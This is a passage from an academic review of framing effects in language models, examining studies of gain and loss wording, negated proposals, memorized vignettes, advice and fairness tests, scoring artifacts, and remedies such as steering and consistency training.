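Ge and colleagues compared their 20 models with 360 people from an online panel and a benchmark that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with this benchmark at 0.86 or higher, and those of the leading conversational models at below 0.5. Neither kind of model chose much like people. The highest correlation between any of these models and the human answers was 0.42.

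Ge and colleagues think that training in mathematical reasoning causes most of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Among smaller open models, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while its mathematical variant behaved like the reasoning models.

The experiments' clearest evidence about description invariance comes from reversing the order of the same two options. This doesn't change the problem, but it strongly affected the conversational models' choices and hardly affected those of the reasoning models.

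They also conclude that conversational models are highly sensitive to gain and loss framing and that reasoning models are not. Their test doesn't measure framing sensitivity, because the "loss frame" changes the outcomes from gains to losses. In one of their three pairs, the gain version offers a choice between 3,500 for sure and an 80% chance of 5,000. The loss version offers a choice between a sure loss of 3,500 and an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Someone who takes the sure option ends up 7,000 richer in the gain version than in the loss version, so the pair tests reflection rather than redescription. A redescription would give the chooser 5,000 at the start, then offer a choice between a sure loss of 1,500 and a 20% chance of losing the 5,000.

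Consider a risk-averse expected utility maximizer with utility

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/2500),

where x is the change in wealth. (With this formula, starting wealth doesn't affect the choice.) The values are:

- with gains, 0.75 for the sure option and 0.8 × 0.86 ≈ 0.69 for the gamble;
- with losses, −3.06 for the sure option and 0.8 × (−6.39) ≈ −5.11 for the gamble.

This chooser takes the sure option both times, and there is nothing inconsistent about that. The sure gain is worth giving up some expected payoff for, and the sure loss is both safer and smaller than the gamble's average loss of 4,000. But if p is how often the chooser picks the gamble, p is 0 in both versions, so

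frame consistency = 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))| = 1 − |0 − 1| = 0.

That is the lowest possible score. Other choosers do better on the same pair:

| Chooser | Choice with gains | Choice with losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected payoff | Gamble | Sure option | 1 |
| Risk-averse, as above | Sure option | Sure option | 0 |
| Prospect theory, 1992 medians | Sure option | Gamble | 1 |
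| Picks at random | Either, half the time | Either, half the time | 1 |

The prospect theory chooser gets the top score of 1 on this pair but would violate description invariance in a real test. For someone who has 5,000 and must choose between losing 1,500 for sure and a 20% chance of losing everything, the 1992 medians predict the gamble, but they predict the sure option when the same choice is described as gains. The risk-averse chooser scores 0 on this pair, although it would satisfy invariance by taking the sure option under both descriptions.

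The other two pairs involve smaller amounts, and the risk-averse chooser scores 1 on both, which brings its average to 0.67. Random choice gets the top score, which may also help explain why people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. They treated the 360 people as one chooser, and a group that splits evenly in both versions looks perfectly consistent.

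Option order could also distort the score. If the gain and loss versions list the options in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will choose the same one in both and score 0. Conversational models were very sensitive to order, so order may also partly explain their low frame consistency.

The reasoning models' results are informative about choices involving money, because anyone who always maximizes expected payoff values money linearly and therefore satisfies description invariance in those choices. But both programs in the disease problem have the same expected number of survivors, so a model that maximizes that number could still choose based on the wording. We therefore can't predict from these results how a reasoning model would answer that problem, although Chandramouli and Gernand cite them in explaining why they tested no reasoning models.

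Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This changed the choices of the leading conversational models a lot and those of the leading reasoning models less. A list of past payoffs isn't a redescription either, because it gives only a sample. In one pair, the options are a 33% chance of 100 and a 34% chance of 96, and their expected payoffs differ by 0.36. Over 20 draws, the option with the higher expected payoff has the higher average only a little more than half the time, so a careful reader of the list could have good reason to choose the other option.

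### A familiar vignette and an edited one

The text used to train language models probably includes many copies of the disease problem and discussions of how people answer it. A model could therefore reproduce the published pattern without any general tendency to gamble when outcomes are described as losses.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) compared familiar and edited versions of several classic problems. They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Its choice is the option with the highest probability. For the framing test, they collected 250 responses for each combination of vignette, wording and option order, 2,000 in total.

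On the original vignette, Jev chose the sure option in all 500 responses under gain wording and in 485 of 500 under loss wording, a gap of 3 points. On the edited vignette it chose the sure option all 1,000 times. The probabilities moved much more:

| Vignette | Probability of the gamble, gain wording | Probability of the gamble, loss wording | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 5% | about 39% | +34 |
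| Edited | about 31% | about 21% | −11 |

The changes are averages over the two option orders that Imperatrice and colleagues tested, and the levels are calculated from the confidence values they report. Loss wording raised the probability of the gamble in the original vignette, as it does in people, and lowered it in the edited one. This reversal appeared only in the probabilities, since the choices showed no effect on the edited vignette.

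The conjunction task, another problem used by Imperatrice and colleagues, suggests that familiarity with a problem might improve a model's answers. The task asks whether it is more probable that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. The second can't be more probable. Jev answered correctly in all 500 responses to the well-known version and wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited one. The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev answered wrongly in 54% of the responses. Someone who tested only the well-known version would have concluded that Jev never makes this mistake.

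None of this proves that Jev memorized the originals. The framing test had only one original and one edited vignette, so something in the new story could have reversed the effect. Repeating each prompt 250 times gives a precise result for that prompt but little information about other problems. In the 30 conjunction scenarios, Jev was always right in eleven and always wrong in nine, so the result from any single vignette can be very misleading.

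Memorization would affect the two kinds of test differently. The conjunction task has a correct answer, so a model that has memorized it looks better at the task than it is. The disease problem has no correct answer, but people's answers to it follow a well-known pattern, and a model that has learned this pattern may look more sensitive to framing than it is with new problems. Its answers to the disease problem would still violate invariance, since they change with the wording, but they wouldn't show how the model treats other choices.

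### Choices and probabilities

Jev's results also raise the question of whether to test a model's choices or its probabilities. Jev's choice changes only when the probability it assigns to choosing the gamble passes 50%, so a rise from 5% to 39% does not change it. An ordinary language model at temperature 1 samples its answer from its probabilities. If it had the same probabilities as Jev on the original vignette, it would show a framing gap of 34 points. A test of choices alone could therefore make one system seem almost perfectly consistent and another less consistent than the average person in the large replications, even if the wording affected their probabilities equally.

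Whether the hidden shift matters depends on how people use the output. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service program that handles a request automatically only if the probability is at least 80%. A rewording that lowers the probability from 83% to 77% sends the request to a human, even though Jev's preferred answer stays the same.

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had models choose between a safe and a risky asset after showing them images unrelated to the payoffs. Images with a more positive mood raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the probability that the models gave for the risky asset being good, so asking only for the probabilities would have missed the effect.

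The two probabilities mean different things, however. In Zheng's experiment, the probability is an estimate about the asset, which can be compared with the correct estimate given the evidence. Jev instead assigns a probability to each possible answer. TypeSafe trains these probabilities to match how often answers are right, but neither program in a disease problem is the right answer. The probability there is therefore better understood as a measure of how strongly Jev favors an answer than as a belief.

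### Redescriptions outside the standard vignette

A vote about survival produced some of the largest effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked models from eight families to imagine that everybody must choose option A or option B. In one version, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than half of the people choose B. In the other, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B.

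The models chose B in 9% of all responses to the first version and 73% to the second. The increase was 90 percentage points for the Claude models, 89 for Llama, 72 for Qwen, 67 for Gemini, 65 for GPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 47 for GLM and 18 for Grok.

Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent and support this with a table of outcomes, but the table includes outcomes that the texts leave out. The first version states that A is safe, whereas the second never states that people who choose A survive if A wins, and it doesn't cover an exact tie. Most readers would probably fill these gaps the way Wang and Zhang do, but a model that chose B in the second version may not have inferred that A was completely safe. The difference in choices may therefore come partly from missing information, as in the usual disease problem.

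The statistics are also weaker than they look. Each model was supposed to answer each version five times, but the number of responses fits the number of listed models in only one of the eight families. Repeated answers from one model at a low temperature are likely to be very similar, so they don't count as independent evidence about a family. The difference between 9% and 73% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the ranking of the families could easily change. Wang and Zhang suggest that models are more sensitive to framing when they can't communicate, but their experiment doesn't test this because it had no condition in which models could communicate.

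Consider a choice between $50 today and $80 in a month. The first option also pays $0 in a month, and the second pays $0 today. Stating these zeros changes neither option, but people tend to be more willing to wait when they see them. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that language models also show this hidden-zero effect.

The same paper reports a magnitude effect (more patience with larger amounts) and a sign effect (a difference between gains and losses). Both involve different amounts of money, so only the hidden-zero effect tests description invariance. The hidden-zero test resembles the experiments that gave people truncated gambles, but its two descriptions are more clearly equivalent, because few readers would expect a payment that nobody mentioned.

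The paper also argues that the models aren't simply repeating published findings. People usually discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, valuing an amount A after a delay t at about A/(1 + kt), so the first month of waiting reduces the value by a larger fraction than a later month does. The models discounted exponentially, at A·δ^t, so each month reduced the value by the same fraction. This is some evidence against imitation, but a model could have learned a few famous effects from its training text without learning the exact shape of the human curve.

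Ordinary paraphrases gave mixed results. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a language model reworded 285 prompts about whether to protect a living being or an object first. Two other models rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, which left 262. The paraphrases caused no statistically reliable shift in the decisions of the four models tested. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions, just as a framing gap of zero can.

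*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) avoided this problem by counting changes item by item. It replaced statements in logical reasoning tasks with logically equivalent ones. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed, about 20 percentage points more than random variation between repeated answers could explain. These tasks have correct answers, so the changes are reasoning errors. If a model fails to recognize two statements as equivalent in a choice problem, it may violate the strict reading of invariance without violating the reflective one.

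### Evidence on newer reasoning models

None of the experiments above tested whether redescribing the same outcomes changes how reasoning models choose between a sure option and a gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand used redescriptions but did not test reasoning models. Ge and colleagues did test them, but with real losses instead of redescriptions. Zhang and colleagues used true redescriptions of the odds of success, but they studied advice instead of this kind of choice.

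*Money Illusion in Large Language Models* put survey questions from 1997 about wages, sales and contracts to six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models generally based their answers on what money can buy rather than its nominal amount, especially when the question asked for an objective assessment. When a question was more subjective, such as how someone would feel, they more often answered as human respondents had. The results cover twelve scenarios and are exploratory. Such a question tests description invariance only if its two versions describe the same real amounts.

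More reasoning reduces another kind of inconsistency without removing it. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between two gambles and to name a price for each, and *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* repeats this comparison with language models. At the lowest reasoning settings, the models chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one in 38.9% of comparisons. At the highest settings, this fell to 25.4%. The opposite mismatch fell from 9.5% to 5.3%.

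Every tested model became more consistent, with Anthropic's models improving the most and OpenAI's the least. The test weakens the idea that a model which reasons at length must have one stable ranking of its options, although it doesn't measure description invariance. If the ranking depends on whether the question asks for a choice or a price, it could also depend on how the outcomes are worded.

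### Similar choices and shared causes

All six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment chose the gamble more often when the outcomes were worded as losses, as people do. This similarity doesn't show that the same process produces both effects. Prospect theory explains the human pattern with a reference point and a curved value function. A language model could produce the same pattern because the published problem was in its training data, because it has learned how people write about such decisions, or because a word like "die" makes the sure option a less likely answer.

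The size of the effects suggests some difference between models and people. Several of the models had gaps more than twice as large as those in the replications with people, and the gaps changed in opposite directions when the models could open more cards. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), a test of prospect theory on language models, found that the models' willingness to take risks depended on the kind of gains or losses in a scenario, as well as on whether it was about gains or losses. People's choices also depend on the subject, so this finding alone doesn't distinguish models from people. But it does mean that a value function estimated from a model's choices between money gambles may not predict its choices about lives.

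Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices of people and language models. People and most of the leading models had similar curves for values and probabilities, although their choices were only weakly correlated. The estimates depended heavily on details of the formula. In one version, the exponent of the human value function was 0.87, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate. In another version, fitted to the same answers, it was 0.04, and both versions matched the human choices about equally well. If the data can't distinguish two such different value functions in people, a similar estimate for a language model is poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

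Language models represent words and numbers as points in a space. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found that large amounts of money lie closer to words about delay and the future than small amounts do. It proposes that such associations make choosing to wait more likely, and that the organization of language may partly cause the human biases as well.

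If this is right, a system can become more patient with larger amounts without the feelings or self-control often used to explain the effect in people. That wouldn't show that people's choices come from the same associations. People wrote the text the models learned from, and if they write about large sums and long waits together because of how they feel about them, the associations would be a result of the human bias rather than its cause.

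Comparing models with each other is more informative, because researchers can know how the training differed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Ge and colleagues found that larger models were generally more human-like. They also found that training for mathematical reasoning moved choices toward the highest expected payoff and usually away from human choices. So learning from human text doesn't by itself determine how human-like a model's choices are.

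A better test of whether framing effects in people and models share a cause would use problems that distinguish between explanations of the human effect. For example, the effect in people usually disappears when the description leaves out the gamble's zero outcome. If a model still showed its usual framing effect in that case, the cause would probably differ from the human one, even if the two effects look similar on the standard problem.

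## Language models giving advice and judgements

People who ask a language model for advice describe the problem themselves. They might say that a treatment works in 60% of cases or that it fails in 40%, without giving the wording much thought. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the wording affects the advice and found that the recommendation changed about a third of the time, although it rarely switched from yes to no.

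### The same odds as success or failure

Zhang and colleagues used 240 scenarios, split evenly among healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both end with the question of what the user should do. A third, neutral wording also states the chance of a positive outcome, so the main comparison is between gain and loss. Each scenario appears in all three wordings at four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), which makes 2,880 prompts.

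Seven models answered each prompt with yes, no or uncertain, and rated the risk of the action from 1 to 5. A group is one scenario at one probability for one model. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups (32.4%), but only 42 groups (0.63%) switched directly between yes and no. In 1,301 groups the answer went from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording, and in 681 it went from yes to uncertain. These two shifts make up 92% of the changes, and in both the loss wording led to more cautious advice. Random variation would have produced about as many shifts toward less cautious advice.

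In the disease problem, loss wording makes people more willing to gamble, but here it made models more likely to advise against a risky action. The users face no sure loss that they could avoid by gambling, so the result looks more like attribute framing.

The models differed widely. The table also shows a follow-up with three of the models, in which the researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style:

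| Model | Recommendation changed, full benchmark | Recommendation changed, conversational prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | not tested |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, each changed their advice in about a third of groups, so working through a problem at length doesn't remove the effect of wording on advice. The ranking of the models is much less certain, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the full benchmark but less sensitive in the follow-up. The same-frame baseline of about 7% comes only from the three models in the follow-up. Nobody measured how often GPT-5 gives different answers to an identical prompt, so some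 of its 33.4% could be noise.

"Uncertain" is often a sensible answer to these questions, because the prompts leave out how much the user could gain or lose. If success doubles the $8,000 and failure loses all of it, a 60% chance of success gains $1,600 on average. If success earns only 10%, the same gamble loses $2,720 on average. A model may therefore be close to the boundary between two answers, where a small shift is enough to change its answer. Loss wording raised the average risk rating by only 0.29 points on the five-point scale. The increase was largest (0.54) when the chance of success was 20% and smallest (0.11) when it was 80%.

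Three people also rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced them. They judged that responses to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 vs. 3.24) and guided the user more directly (3.55 vs. 3.23). Users would therefore probably notice a difference in tone even when the recommendation stays the same.

Information leakage could justify some of this sensitivity to framing. A user who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be more worried than one who mentions the 60% chance of success, and a good adviser might take that into account. In the benchmark, a template determined the wording, so it revealed nothing about the user, but a model has no access to that information. The justification is weaker when users copy a figure from a leaflet or a website, because the wording then reflects someone else's choice.

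### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the 32 conversational scenarios. The first replaced the sentence about the odds with one that gave the probabilities of both success and failure, which cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. The second kept the original sentence but told the model to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative, which cut the rate to 22.8%.

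The first remedy is a small canonical representation. It translates "a 60% chance that it will" and "a 40% chance that it will not" into the same sentence:

K(gain) = K(loss) = "60% that it will, 40% that it will not".

The two prompts differed only in the part that was translated, so after the translation the model receives identical text both times. A framing effect is impossible, and the remaining 6.7% is the usual variation between repeated answers, which is why it is so close to the 7% baseline. The improvement doesn't show that the models got better at recognizing equivalent descriptions, because the translation removed the difference in wording.

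This is still useful to anyone building an advice system, but the hard part becomes translating the user's description into the standard form. In the benchmark, the sentence giving the odds is in a marked position, and the complementary probability can be found by one subtraction. A real user might write that the surgeon has "lost a few patients", or give a five-year survival rate and a one-year complication rate. Designers must also choose which outcome the standard form states first. Putting failure first would be just as consistent but might lead to more cautious advice.

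The answer format may have made the instruction to ignore framing less effective. The format put the recommendation first and the explanation last, so a model that answers directly had to give its recommendation before it could write down the missing probability. An instruction that let the model write down the probability first might work better.

Neither remedy makes the advice good. A model that answers yes to everything gets a perfect score for consistency. In the startup example, it would recommend the investment whether the user stood to gain $1,600 or lose $2,720 on average. Zhang and colleagues also say that consistency in their results doesn't show that the advice is good, since most of their scenarios don't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

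### Fairness judgments

Wording can also change how biased a model appears to be. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, took three existing tests of social bias and compared positive and negative versions of the questions. They define framing disparity as

FD = Bias(P⁺) − Bias(P⁻),

where P⁺ is the set of positively worded prompts, P⁻ is the set of negatively worded ones, and Bias is whatever score the original test uses. A disparity of zero means that the model is equally biased under both wordings, which could mean very biased under both.

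One test describes two people and asks a question that the description can't settle, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". The score is positive if the model's guesses follow a stereotype and negative if they go against it. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, bias was about twice as large on average for negative questions as for positive ones. The largest disparity was −41, for Llama 3.2 3B on questions about disability, where it scored −13 on positive questions and 28 on negative ones. This pattern would result if the model tended to name the disabled person for both kinds of question. The disparity would then come from a failure to reverse the answer when the question reverses, not from a prejudice that grows stronger under negative wording.

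The second test uses prompts that invite the model to repeat a stereotype, and here the effect was reversed. All eight models gave more harmful responses to the positive wording. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rate was 8.8% with the positive wording, compared with 3.5% otherwise. Lim and colleagues think a stereotype is harder to recognize as harmful when the prompt states it as praise.

In the third test, models make yes-or-no decisions about people from different groups. Lim and colleagues also asked an inverted version of each question, in which "no" was the favorable answer. The score compares the log odds of a favorable decision for one group with those for a majority group under the same wording, so a general tendency to answer yes largely cancels out. For Gemma 3 12B, the score for non-binary people compared with men was 0.215 under positive wording and −0.247 under negative wording. Their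 odds of a favorable decision were typically about 24% higher than men's under the positive wording and about 22% lower under the negative wording. Someone who tested only one wording would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group the model favors.

Some of these pairs are not redescriptions of the same claim. Lim and colleagues treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype, but a person could consistently accept one and reject the other. The inverted yes-or-no questions test description invariance better, because approving a person and not rejecting them are usually the same decision.

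Their remedy asks the model to consider the question in the opposite wording, write guidelines for a fair answer, and then revise its first answer. On the test with "Unknown" answers, this reduced framing disparity by 92% and bias by 93% on average. The two reductions are closely connected, because a model with almost no bias under either wording can't have a large gap between them. Other prompting methods also reduced overall bias, but the gap often remained. Unlike the sentence with both probabilities, this remedy makes the model produce the missing description itself, which requires several extra rounds of output for each question.

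### Negated proposals

Another way to ask about the same action is to negate the proposal. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal, such as "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" or the same sentence with "should not". In two longer versions, the proposal was to save the daughter even if it meant robbing the store, or not to save her if it did. Each model answered each version 30 times.

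Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not rob" as support for robbery. Treating agreement with one proposal as equivalent to disagreement with the other is the matching m in the earlier notation for description invariance. When the proposal used "should", support for the proposed actions was 25% to 31% in all three groups of models. When it used "should not", support was 27% for Chinese commercial models, 40% for American commercial models and 80% for small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap between a model's highest and lowest support across the four versions averaged 52 percentage points.

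An 80% rate of support for things like robbery sounds alarming, but the models never said that they supported it. They only disagreed with a sentence containing "not". Several different responders would give the same answers:

| Responder | Agrees with "should rob" | Agrees with "should not rob" |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes robbery and reads both sentences correctly | 0% | 100% |
| Opposes robbery but ignores the word "not" | 0% | 0% |
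| Disagrees with every proposal | 0% | 0% |
| Opposes robbery in the first case, supports it in the second | 0% | 0% |
| Considers robbery permissible but not required | 0% | 0% |

Only the fourth responder's preference depends on the wording. The second misread a sentence, and the last is consistent, because "should" and "should not" can both be false. Agreement rates alone can separate these cases only when a model's answers vary, since a model that ignores "not" should then agree with both sentences equally often.

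Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, report such rates for 16 models. With p₀ and p₁ as the rates of agreement with the "should" and "should not" versions, they use

p₀ + p₁ − 1,

which is zero for a consistent responder. It was −0.54 for the four small open-weight models, −0.08 for the American commercial models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones. They interpret the first figure as blindness to negation, and on average these models did agree with both versions about equally often (24% and 23%).

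The results for individual dilemmas don't fit so well with the interpretation that the models ignored negation. The small models agreed with "should rob" 52% of the time and with "should not rob" 0% of the time, whereas a model that ignored "not" would have agreed with both equally often. In a military dilemma, they always agreed that a soldier should fire on a building and always disagreed that he should not. A responder who understood both sentences and favored firing would give the same answers, though Elkins and Chun describe this as ignoring the negation.

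For more direct evidence, two people read the explanations that models gave with their answers and classified 198 responses by what the text supported. Of the 102 responses that the agree-or-disagree score counted as supporting the action, 39 did not support it, and 25 of those opposed it. For example, a model might disagree with "should not rob" and then explain that robbery is wrong. These contradictions appeared in 32% of responses from the small open-weight models, compared with 3% to 5% from the commercial ones. Only one of the 198 responses treated an action as permissible but not required, so the explanation in the last row of the table accounts for very little.

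Some of the instability remains after this correction. The human coders' figures imply that support was 34% under "should", 26% under "should not" and 42% under the longer negated version. But the agree-or-disagree score, averaged over the 16 models, rises from about 28% to 42% when "should" becomes "should not", so the correction reverses the direction of that change. The sample includes few responses to the versions without a negation, so it gives only a rough estimate of the true change, but the reversal shows how much of the apparent shift in moral opinion could come from misread sentences and answers that don't match their explanations.

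The longer versions are harder to interpret. Disagreeing that the parents "should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" also counts as support for robbery, although a reader may only be objecting to not saving her. Small open-weight models disagreed with such proposals 97% of the time in the larger audit, which raises their overall score.

In one comparison, reasoning reduced Grok 4.1's average gap between versions from 48 points to 23. Other model families showed smaller improvements. Individual scores can also depend on the analysis, since Gemini 3 Flash had a gap of zero in one paper and 18 points in the other.

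### Prices and inflation

*Money Illusion in Large Language Models* includes a test similar to Arrow's shopper example. It asks models to imagine that all prices and incomes have risen by 25%, so an armchair they had planned to buy for $400 now costs $500. The correct answer is that the purchase is as attractive as before. The paper reports that 67% of the models' answers were correct, compared with 55% of people's answers in the original 1997 survey. For selling a desk whose price had risen by the same amount, the figures were 65% and 42%. Most of the other answers were in the direction money illusion predicts, with less willingness to buy and more willingness to sell.

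Another question keeps the options fixed and changes their explanation. A company must choose now between two contracts for computers that it will deliver in two years. One fixes the price at $1,200, and the other uses the market price at delivery. The "real" wording explains that a fixed price makes profit depend on inflation. The "nominal" wording describes the fixed price as $1,200 for sure and the market price as a gamble. The neutral wording gives only the terms. The shares choosing the market price were:

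| Wording | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 81% |
| Neutral | 72% | 54% |
| Nominal | 60% | 59% |

The difference between real and nominal wording is 40 points for the models and 22 for people. The contracts have the same terms in every version, but only the real wording includes the fact that production costs will rise with inflation. A reader of the nominal version has to work this out.

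The models did much better than people when asked directly which raise left someone better off in economic terms. They chose a 2% raise without inflation over a 5% raise with 4% inflation 98% of the time, compared with 71% for people. When asked which employee was happier, the models chose the one with the 2% raise only 47% of the time. These are different questions, so giving different answers is not inconsistent. A model may well correctly identify the 2% raise as the larger gain in real income and still predict that people would be happier with the 5% raise.

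The percentages pool ten answers from each of the six models. A pooled share of 60% could mean that every model split its answers, or that some always chose one contract and some always chose the other. Some responses named the money illusion or cited the original survey, so the models' training data clearly included at least some of this material.

### How much the scoring contributes

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions with known answers. They wrote each prompt in twelve ways, changing the instructions and answer format but not the question.

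Many standard tests score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer labels. If the prompt leads the model to answer in another form, a correct answer can count as wrong. With this scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Model rankings also became much more stable. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between two prompt versions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

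This is strong evidence that average accuracy depends less on the prompt than earlier studies suggested, but weaker evidence that individual answers stay the same. Human raters found that the result, right or wrong, was the same across all twelve versions for 73% of questions and varied for the other 27%. It varied for 48% of the hardest science questions.

The problem hardly affects the results of Zhang and colleagues, because their models had to return yes, no or uncertain in a fixed field, and more than 99% of the expected answers were usable. The choice experiments described earlier also recorded which option a model picked, without comparing free text to an answer key. The objection applies most to scores that use probabilities directly, such as the yes-or-no decisions in *DeFrame*. If one wording makes a model more likely to start with an explanation than with "yes" or "no", the probabilities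 of those two words could shift for reasons unrelated to the decision. Repeating the prompt wouldn't reveal this, because the error would occur every time with that wording.

The negation audits have a different scoring problem. Models answered in the right format, but the format forced them to either agree or disagree. Using a judge model didn't solve this. When Elkins and Chun had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses, it was right 81% of the time but never used the categories for uncertain answers or refusals. Judge models seem reliable at deciding whether an answer matches a known solution, but much less reliable at recognizing that a response takes no side.

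### Training and steering

Another approach is to train the model itself to give the same answer to different wordings. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) does this without using known correct answers. The model answers several versions of a prompt, and training treats the most common answer as the right one for all of them. A second part of the training moves the model's internal representations of the minority and less confident versions toward those of the confident majority. On 11 datasets with 4 to 15 versions of each prompt, the method improved agreement and performance, even on prompt formats left out of training.

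Gain and loss wordings are a difficult case for this method. If a model answers yes to one and uncertain to the other, there is no majority. Adding more paraphrases doesn't solve the problem, because three gain versions and two loss versions would give the gain answer a majority. The choice of which wordings to include can therefore determine the answer. The method improves performance when the majority is usually right, as it often is on questions with known answers. When either option is reasonable, the method produces consistency but doesn't ensure that the chosen answer is better.

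A third approach changes the model's internal state while it is answering. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, ran two sets of prompts through Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. One set encouraged the model to rely on a mental shortcut and the other warned against it. The average difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases gives a direction v. During an answer, they changed the activations h at one layer to

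h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% across four families of bias.

Random directions worked almost as well as the learned ones, which did only 1.6% better. A direction learned for one family of bias also worked about as well on the others. The method may therefore be disturbing the model in a general way rather than removing a specific bias. For the family that includes framing, steering also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other tests by 10.8 percentage points, whereas Llama lost less than one point on average across the four families.

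Huang and colleagues classify framing as a bias in information processing, but their data for that family measure whether a model's choice between two items depends on which comes first, not whether it depends on gain or loss wording. Without steering, order changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. Order effects also violate description invariance, but a method that reduces them may not reduce the effect of framing outcomes with "saved" or "die". Telling the models to avoid the bias made almost no difference to order effects either.

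They also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations which of the two instructions it had received, and the classifiers were right 98% of the time for this family. The instruction therefore leaves a clear trace in the model, but this doesn't show that the model contains a corresponding "bias" that produces its answers, because the two instructions differ in wording and a classifier could detect that difference alone.

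### Where the sensitivity comes from

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a very large amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and on human preferences. If the sensitivity to wording comes from pretraining, changing the fine-tuning data may only hide it or shift it slightly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studies cognitive biases in language models in general and concludes that they originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning then modifies them.

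Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Itay Itzhak and others in which fine-tuning on instructions amplified some biases. The effect of mathematical training in Ge and colleagues' experiment also suggests that later training can greatly change risky choices.

Comparing finished models can't show whether the framing gap comes from pretraining or fine-tuning, because models from different companies differ in both. For a clearer test, researchers could take two pretrained models, fine-tune each on the same two sets of examples, and measure the gap in all four resulting models. A gap that depended mostly on the pretrained model would come mainly from pretraining. If it depended mostly on the examples, developers could reduce it by choosing better ones. The answer could differ between kinds of framing, since a model might learn the published answers to the disease problem in pretraining but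 learn from human feedback to be cautious when a user mentions failure.

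## Formal theories in which choice depends on the description

Expected utility theory defines preferences over lotteries or acts, not their descriptions, so it cannot represent a framing effect. Since the late 1990s, economists and philosophers have proposed theories that include the description. Some attach a frame to each choice and leave open how the frame affects it. Others propose that people miss the equivalence between two descriptions, give more weight to possibilities listed separately, or think only about the topics a sentence brings to mind.

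### Choice functions with frames

In the standard economic model, a choice function picks one option c(A) from each set A of available options. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) add a second input, the frame f, so that c(A, f) is the option a person picks from A under that frame. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as the order of names on a ballot or the default option in an online shop. Gain and loss wordings can also be frames in this sense.

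The modeler has to decide in advance what is irrelevant. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who picks a man from the set A for a woman f. The choice depends on f for a good reason, so f isn't a frame, although the notation would allow it. Similarly, if readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the wording changes their beliefs about the options, so it isn't just a frame.

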